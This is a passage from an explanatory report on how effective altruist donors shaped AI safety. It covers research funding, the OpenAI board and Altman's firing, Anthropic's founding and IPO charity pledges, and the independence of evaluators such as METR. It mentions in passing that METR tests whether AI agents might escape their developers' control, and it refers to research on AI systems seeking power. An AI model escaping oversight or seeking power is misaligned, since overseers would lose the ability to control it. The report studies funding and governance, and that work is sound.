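Lack of money also doesn't explain why so much of the work skips peer review. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a better reason. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then the best AI models may have changed. But researchers can put a paper online immediately and also submit it to a conference, as most machine learning researchers do. Conference reviewing has serious faults, including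 reviewers who use ChatGPT to do the job for them, but it at least puts a paper in front of people its authors don't know.

### Which research has gained and which has gone short

Interpretability has grown quickly, particularly the "mechanistic" kind, in which researchers try to work out the exact steps a model follows. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers connected with them. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation: students needed advisers and funders needed grantees.

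Some of this research would almost certainly have happened without the movement's donors. Academics who study language software complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing their methods, which implies that similar work already existed. AI companies also have commercial reasons to find out why their products go wrong, but their interest is not guaranteed. Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back some of its mechanistic work in the same week that Transformer published its article. The grants probably made the field grow faster and drew more young researchers to mechanistic interpretability.

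More theoretical research depends much more on donors. Agent foundations, for instance, is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. It has no obvious commercial product. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $244,000 for a network of people who work on it, and several hundred thousand dollars more for individual theorists.

Studies of how AI affects people appear to have received too little support. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers from every discipline agreed that the field needs more evidence about people, but many said they lacked time, money or access to participants. Technical researchers valued such studies less than other researchers did and were less likely to work with people from other disciplines. When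 safety researchers do bring in volunteers, for example to judge a debate between two AI systems, they usually treat the volunteers as part of the test rather than as the subject of study.

Explainable AI, an older field than interpretability, developed ways for software to give reasons for its answers, assuming this would help people use it well. When researchers finally tested the explanations on real users, some of them made people trust the software too much and make worse decisions. Interpretability researchers could make a similar mistake if they never check how human supervisors use their results.

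The survey shows what researchers find difficult, not how much money each method receives. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and 71% of the respondents worked at universities. Lack of money is only part of the problem. Some researchers doubted that human studies produce valid evidence, and others met resistance from mentors or institutions.

### When the main donor leaves

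In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few smaller areas that together made up less than 5% of its giving. These included research on whether AI systems might be conscious and deserve moral concern, and projects run by the rationalist community. Moskovitz explained that supporting an area used up his attention and reputation as well as his money. Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer use his money to fund projects in these areas, even ones they thought were excellent.

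Other donors filled some of the gaps. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost its largest source of grants and asked the site's readers for donations. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for it, including a matching pledge of $500,000. Longview set up a private fund for research on the possible minds of AI systems, and Macroscopic supports work on their welfare.

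This has become a recognised way of dividing up the field. The evaluator who criticised the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to ignore the organisations it fully supports and pay for the good projects it won't fund. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, by Coefficient's staff, gives a similar reason for wanting more donors. The staff said they could typically offer outsiders opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants. They were trying to attract donors, so the figure may be too high. If it is roughly right, some of the best projects in the field were short of money for reasons that had little to do with their quality.

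Moskovitz has since partly reversed course by supporting Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure runs. He chooses which projects receive his money, with advice from the evaluators, and Lightcone charges a 3% fee.

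## What part did effective altruists play at OpenAI and Anthropic?

People with ties to effective altruism sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2023, and two of them voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. People with such ties also helped found Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival, and supplied most of its money for the first two years. They hoped that careful people at the leading companies would make AI safer. Others who share their fears about AI think they mainly helped speed up its development.

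### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old when it approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a different arrangement, which the two agreed on in March 2017. OpenAI would get $30 million over three years to spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

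Open Philanthropy received no shares and valued the partnership more than anything the money would buy, according to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk. It also expected companies with the best researchers to be essential for safety research, and DeepMind was the only other company that clearly qualified. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more work on alignment and on future policy problems.

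OpenAI's founders had at first stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards Open Philanthropy's view. Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreements, but said it would not be surprised if new ones arose.

At the bottom of the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two most promising organisations.

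Critics objected immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion, then OpenAI must be gaining Open Philanthropy's endorsement instead. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The money probably mattered more than Hoffman supposed. OpenAI said in 2024 that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied about a fifth of the total.

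It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board, because there is little public evidence of which decisions he changed. After Musk left in early 2018, the board consisted of Karnofsky, Altman and OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to OpenAI. In 2019, while Karnofsky was still a director, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time. He left the board in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic.

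### Why the board fired Sam Altman

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, two of whom had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The others were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

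On 17 November Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Brockman resigned, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the firing. Within five days Altman was back in charge, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats.

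Most of the evidence since Altman's firing suggests that the board was not trying to stop a dangerous technology. Many people had assumed that effective altruists were doing so, which was a natural guess given how little the directors had said. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for two days while Altman was out, wrote that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, also attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about safety or the pace of development. It found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, on the day Altman rejoined the board, so the review is not very strong evidence by itself.

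Sworn testimony is better evidence of why Altman was fired. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts that Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Newsday reported Toner's testimony that the firing began when Sutskever came to her with his worries, and that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" rather than any one act. Sutskever had been thinking about the problem for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes testimony from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Neither Sutskever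 nor Murati has any known tie to effective altruism.

Toner and McCauley also had complaints. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. On a 2024 podcast, she had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit business at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

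Two other facts fit the idea that effective altruism was behind Altman's firing. Shortly before it, Altman had criticised Toner for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. After firing him, the board asked Dario Amodei to take over and perhaps merge the two companies, according to Wikipedia's article *Dario Amodei*. Amodei declined both. The directors were evidently willing to let a rival with a reputation for caution take over OpenAI.

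Effective altruism probably helps explain why Toner and McCauley cared so much about whether Altman was candid, since they saw the board as a safeguard against a dangerous mistake. But the complaints began with OpenAI's executives, and Toner and McCauley could not have fired Altman without Sutskever's and D'Angelo's votes.

The episode was a bad sign for anyone hoping to influence an AI company through its board. The directors had the legal power to fire the chief executive, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them. According to ABC7 News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return, although he had planned to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary.

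### How Anthropic began

Dario Amodei was practising something like effective altruism before it had a name. As a physics student at Princeton, he found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog, and he gave $10,000 through it the following year. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, Amodei (2010) compared VillageReach, which improved the delivery of vaccines to children, with Stop TB, which funded tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545, and that Stop TB prevented a death for $150 to $750. Amodei thought an adult's death was worse than an infant's, which favoured Stop TB, but he gave the whole donation to VillageReach. He was also the 43rd person to take the Giving What We Can pledge.

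His interest in AI is just as old. A New York Times investigation, which Estadão published in Portuguese as *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, reports that in 2007 he was reading Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. A school friend recalled him saying that people had to build AI the right way or we would be finished.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left in late 2020 with his sister and several colleagues. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they were worried, among other things, that the company under Altman was putting products ahead of safety research. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei blamed distrust and dishonesty. OpenAI's directors made much the same complaint three years after he left. The Amodeis founded Anthropic in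 2021 with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven had moved in rationalist and effective altruist circles, according to the Times investigation.

Donors to AI safety also funded Anthropic's start. Jaan Tallinn led its first round of investment in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. FTX supplied $500 million of that, about 70% of all the money Anthropic had raised by then. After FTX collapsed, its estate sold most of the stake for $884 million in early 2024 and the rest a few months later for about $450 million. FTX's creditors therefore made a large profit on Bankman-Fried's investment.

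Anthropic has close links with Karnofsky. Shultz (2026) reports in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the website for his 2017 wedding to Daniela Amodei described them both as "excited about effective altruism". He helped to run Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, until July 2023, by which time she had been president of Anthropic, a company building advanced AI, for more than two years. This was a serious conflict of interest, though there is no public evidence that it changed any particular grant. Karnofsky then left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman reported that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its most powerful models.

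Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. In 2025 they included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the movement, goes further in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and pointing out that Dario Amodei was one of the earliest effective altruists. Torres is right about Amodei's past, and the movement clearly shaped the company's founders and its early finances, but that doesn't mean it runs Anthropic. Dario and his sister Daniela Amodei both now say they are not effective altruists, and Amazon and Google are among the largest outside investors.

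### Should people who fear AI help to build it?

The founders of Anthropic thought that powerful AI was coming anyway and that it would be better if people who took the danger seriously were among those leading its development. They could then do safety research on the most advanced models and set standards that rivals would have to match. Critics reply that people like them helped start the race they feared.

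Much of the history supports the critics. In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a way to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They meant it as a step towards getting AI to do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and others at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as companies spend more on data and computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend more. Brown was the lead author of the paper that introduced GPT-3 the same year. Other researchers would probably have done this work eventually, but nobody knows how much later.

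Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back until March 2023. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. Supporters count this as proof that one careful company can improve the others. *Two Anthropics* points out that pressure from regulators could also explain why the companies' rules look alike, and that Anthropic had meanwhile become one of the most aggressive companies in building larger models.

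Anthropic has since weakened its own standard. The company originally promised not to train or release models that might cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. A later version of the policy dropped the firm promise, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese business site. Kaplan said that stopping training would not help anyone, and Karnofsky acknowledged that he had pushed for the change. A pause by one company may achieve little while its rivals carry on. If so, a company that wants to stay at the front can't promise much that its rivals don't, and the hope of raising standards by example looks weaker.

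The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its AI, Claude, should think and behave, and he still works on it, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his decision and the case against it. He thinks there is a double-digit chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try building it yet.

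Carlsmith believes the only kind of argument that could justify trying now is that someone else will do it anyway. If they will, a company like Anthropic can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study the most advanced models and publish what it learns, show the public when those models behave in frightening ways, and support regulation of its own industry. Carlsmith thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, although he is less sure than he would like to be. When he imagines the world without Anthropic, it seems worse to him, but he admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would all be doing something else.

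He also thinks a person can do good work at a company that does harm overall. This seems right, but it makes the choice of job very important. At the same company, someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour and someone who makes training more efficient may have opposite effects on the risk.

Carlsmith goes through several other objections:

- **Campaigning from outside.** Companies have strong incentives to resist limits on AI, so people who want those limits may do better elsewhere. Carlsmith wants limits too, but replies that they would mostly buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do.
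- **Concentration of talent.** Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and makes them less willing to criticise it. He concedes this and is going anyway.
- **Freedom to speak.** He negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval unless he is writing about his own work there. He expects to feel some informal pressure all the same.
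- **Money.** An employee with shares loses money if the company slows down. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to see the shares fall or to leave.

The last reply is the least satisfying, because refusing the shares would be a simpler safeguard, especially for someone who may have to advise that a model is unsafe.

Carlsmith is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the AI race unilaterally at some point, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

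The dispute grew sharper in 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two months before his shares would have vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the stage of training that makes models capable. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, quotes his farewell note, which warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, is suspicious of the story because Coxon had belonged to the movement's network and feared AI before he joined either company. If that is correct, Coxon is an even better example for the critics, because he already feared AI and still spent three years making it more powerful.

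Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month. His supporters can say that the call carries more weight coming from the head of a leading AI company than from an outside campaigner. His critics can answer that he was asking for relief from a race he had helped to run. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the whole movement has grown too close to the companies and that others should now lead the opposition to them.

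Whether Anthropic would ever drop out depends mostly on its seven founders. According to Huxiu, they kept 50.1% of the votes through a single special share when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote them on whether to stop or carry on.

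## What happens when AI company shares pay for AI safety?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff have promised to give away a large part of those shares. At the offer price, the promised shares are worth about $248 billion, more than a hundred times what the known funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. Very little has reached charities yet, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Some will probably go to organisations that judge AI companies, and their income would then depend on the share price of a company they judge.

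### What the founders, the staff and the company have promised

| Source | Value at the $83 offer price | Who chooses the recipients | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | The seven co-founders | By November 2027, some from about May |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Anthropic's match of employee gifts | $46 billion | Employees | After the employee gives |
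| Employee pledges | $20 billion | Employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |

The co-founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. All seven say they will give away 80% of their equity, an average of about $16 billion each. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic told investors the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. In March 2026, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. Its value has nearly tripled since then without anyone promising more, and it would shrink if the share price fell.

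About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme. When they pledge shares to charity, the company matches them three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees.

Suppose an early employee gives 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the offer price. Anthropic adds 30,000, so charity gets 40,000 shares worth $3.32 million. If a newer colleague gives the same number, Anthropic adds only 10,000, so charity gets 20,000 shares worth $1.66 million. If the price halves before anyone can sell, the early employee's gift, including the match, is also worth $1.66 million.

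Anthropic pays its part in Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed for its listing, these shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, and they generally become ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. The other shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had booked a non-cash expense for its giving.

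Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many will then use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time. These funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year, so a gift can sit in one for years before it reaches a working charity.

Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund and put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the company's total in June 2026. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the offer price. The next addition could therefore come at about $124.50 a share.

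The Fund's purposes are still vague. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company might make large donations to ordinary non-profits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. It does not name outside AI safety research as a purpose, and says Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company. It also says the Fund's shares will never pay for lobbying or political giving. That rule does not cover Anthropic's other money, and the company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

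The Fund is a limited liability company rather than a foundation, which in the US would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and publish its tax returns. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) quotes Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, as saying that with Anthropic's structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on what the Fund does and to say more about how it will run.

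### What the $156 billion estimate includes

The most quoted estimate of how much could go to charity is TechCrunch's $156 billion. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) divides this into $80 billion for the Fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion for the match. Only the Fund's shareholding is public. TechCrunch inferred the rest from the more than 550 million shares Anthropic set aside to match pledges made before 30 September. If its estimates are right, the average match is about 2.3 to 1, which implies that roughly two thirds of the pledged stock came from people who qualify for the higher rate.

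The estimate leaves out the co-founders and assumes a price of about $95 a share, where the stock traded early on its first day. The shares opened at $111.50, closed that day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. At that price, the same promises were worth about $144 billion. The $12 billion drop in those four days was more than six times what AI safety funders expect to give in all of 2026.

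The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion and larger than the Fund's, but the two differ more in control. The Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, as Olson (2026) noted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, whereas Anthropic owns its Fund outright. On paper, the Foundation could therefore put its charitable aims ahead of OpenAI's profits, while the Fund has no such power over Anthropic. But each holds nearly all its wealth in the shares of one AI company, so it can give more when that company does well.

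### Where the donors mean to give

Hardly any of the donors have said where their money will go. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one of the few public hints when he said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts. This savings programme for American children is unrelated to AI safety or any of effective altruism's usual causes.

Most predictions rely on Anthropic's links to effective altruism. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. This is decent evidence that Anthropic has more effective altruists than its rivals, but much weaker evidence about the rest of its staff, since the company now employs 5,300 people.

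Charities for the global poor are preparing for a windfall anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle is that recipients need phones, so it raised money to build a supply chain for handsets costing about $15 each (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). GiveWell is also likely to benefit, because donors can let its researchers choose charities for them.

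Animal charities are hopeful too. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. He told Pollard he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. So far he has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

In AI safety, Transformer expects the money to go mainly to groups that test models, do alignment research or propose moderate rules. It expects little for MIRI or for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. This seems plausible even if every donor is sincere. People who chose to work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company can build advanced AI responsibly, and they will tend to fund research that makes sense on that assumption.

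At the 23 November share price, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $70 billion. If even a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $700 million a year, about 38% of the $1.85 billion expected from all funders in 2026.

This money is safer than Sam Bankman-Fried's was in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who started much of the discussion among effective altruists, pointed out that employees earned these shares legitimately, so charities would not have to return their grants if the AI boom ended. Charities could still repeat another mistake from 2022 by hiring people before the money to pay them has arrived.

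### How a fall in the share price would reach grantees

If a foundation had $10 billion, including $6 billion in the shares of one AI company, and those shares halved in value, it would lose $3 billion, or 30% of its assets. If it paid out 5% of its assets a year, its annual grants would fall from $500 million to $350 million.

If the foundation had already promised $300 million for that year and kept its promises, the money left for new grants would fall by three quarters, from $200 million to $50 million. Organisations applying for the first time or seeking renewal would bear the whole cut. If the shares doubled instead, the foundation would have $16 billion and could raise its grants by 60%.

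An organisation that depends on grants funded by shares in an AI company has a financial reason to want that company to prosper, even if the company has never paid it anything. It is unclear whether that reason is strong enough to change anyone's behaviour.

The financial incentive to hide a damaging finding is probably weak for an individual evaluator. Suppose an evaluator with a $10 million grant publishes a report so damaging that the shares fall by 5%. The foundation loses $300 million, which is 3% of its assets. If it cuts every grant by 3%, the evaluator loses $300,000. Few researchers would hide a dangerous finding to avoid that loss, and a reputation for hiding findings would hurt them far more.

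The foundation's own loss is a thousand times larger. The pressure is therefore more likely to affect which groups a funder supports than what those groups write. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. There is no public evidence of this motive, and a funder may reject a protest group for many other reasons. But outsiders can't easily rule it out while the funder's wealth is in the company's shares.

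### What Moskovitz and Tuna hold in Anthropic

A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that they had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The newspaper reported that the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. The spokesman would not name the non-profit, according to the article as quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

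A more specific charge has circulated since September, when Bass (2026) alleged on X that Good Ventures held over $7 billion of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio, and that METR depended on it. The New York Times report supports the claim that a non-profit linked to the couple received a very valuable stake. It does not confirm that the non-profit is Good Ventures, how much the stake is worth, or what share of any foundation's assets it makes up.

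Giving the shares away deals with one conflict of interest, because the couple no longer get richer when Anthropic does, but it may leave another in place. If the non-profit uses the shares to pay for AI safety grants, rather than something unrelated, its grantees are in the same position as those in the example above.

Moskovitz has publicly criticized Anthropic, even though doing so could hurt his investment. He told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He had also worried on social media that the company was moving too fast, just as it was trying to sell more than $80 billion of shares.

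### Who pays the evaluators?

The most important organization here is METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access to the company similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

METR says it is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted money from AI companies. The Audacious Project gave it its first large grant. Its other named supporters include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis and the UK AI Security Institute. It also receives money from Longview's pooled funds and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient as supporters.

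These disclosures contradict Bass's claim that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. A milder version of the charge is true, because Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps fund METR. METR's list gives no amounts and mentions "many others", so it is impossible to say how much of its money comes from him.

Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, once wrote that it would accept donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the donations stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies. This rule will cost it more than it did before, because those employees are about to become some of the richest donors in the field.

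Other organisations are less strict. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer reported that, as of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from those companies' staff. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the groups that might review it. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a gift from an employee who still owns shares gives the reviewer an indirect one.

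METR may have bigger problems than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

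METR also depends on the AI companies for large amounts of free computing on their models, which it could not easily buy. It uses the computing to test the models and for its other research. Getting different donors would not change that dependence, or Anthropic's power to withdraw access.

METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has published a standard for independent evaluations. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the whole group is too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, while staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman's example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum, and has worked at OpenAI, the think tank CSET and Longview.

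Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine oil companies whose investors fund the charities that set up the industry's environmental inspectors. Most people would trust those inspectors less. The comparison is fair as a point about trust, but it can't show that any particular evaluation was wrong.

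A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the forum's standard overlooks pending job offers and recent employment, and lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The omission of job offers may be the more serious gap, because an evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic could gain far more from pleasing the company than from any change in a foundation's assets.

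The obvious alternative to philanthropy is for the company to pay. Anthropic is doing this with Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will also evaluate it from the inside. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic admitted when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. The company also said, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's connection to Anthropic, through its donors, is more distant than Accenture's, since Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

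### How well the safeguards work

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient announced a policy of donating its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is a strong safeguard because the charity has no part in judging AI companies, so nobody's view of AI affects its income, and Coefficient's policy grants can't raise the value of Coefficient's own portfolio.

But Coefficient announced the policy well over a year after Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit. That stake may be worth far more than all the new investments together. Moskovitz and Tuna could settle most of the argument by naming the non-profit and saying what its money is for.

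Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that no single donor dominates it, and it has shown that a fund can reach a useful size this way. If the whole field did the same, it would give up most of the new money. A rule about employers also doesn't cover donors who have never worked in AI but own a lot of AI shares.

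Having more donors protects grantees if one funder changes its mind, but it protects them much less from a falling market if the new donors all got rich from AI. An organisation supported equally by Anthropic employees, the OpenAI Foundation and a donor with a Google fortune has three funders, but a general slump in AI shares would hurt all of them at once. Donors can reduce this danger by selling their shares as soon as they are allowed to and holding other assets until they make their grants. That would also give the organisations they fund less reason to care about the share price.

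Disclosure is easier than any of these measures and would help with most of them. If evaluators published how much each donor gave, and large donors published their stakes in AI companies, readers could judge the conflict of interest. Disclosure would not remove the conflict, and some people may trust the evaluators less because of it.

Government funding would not depend on share prices at all. METR already gets some from Britain and the European Union. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news either.

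## How did the movement gain influence on AI policy, and who opposes it?

Effective altruist donors have influenced AI policy mainly by paying for experts. They paid to place technical advisers in Congress and federal agencies, create one think tank and expand the AI work of another. When officials suddenly needed help with AI in 2023, they often turned to people the movement had funded. People who share the movement's fears about AI have since spent far more on elections, with less success. Their opponents include technology investors, developers of open models and the Trump administration, which now attacks effective altruism by name.

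### Fellows and think tanks

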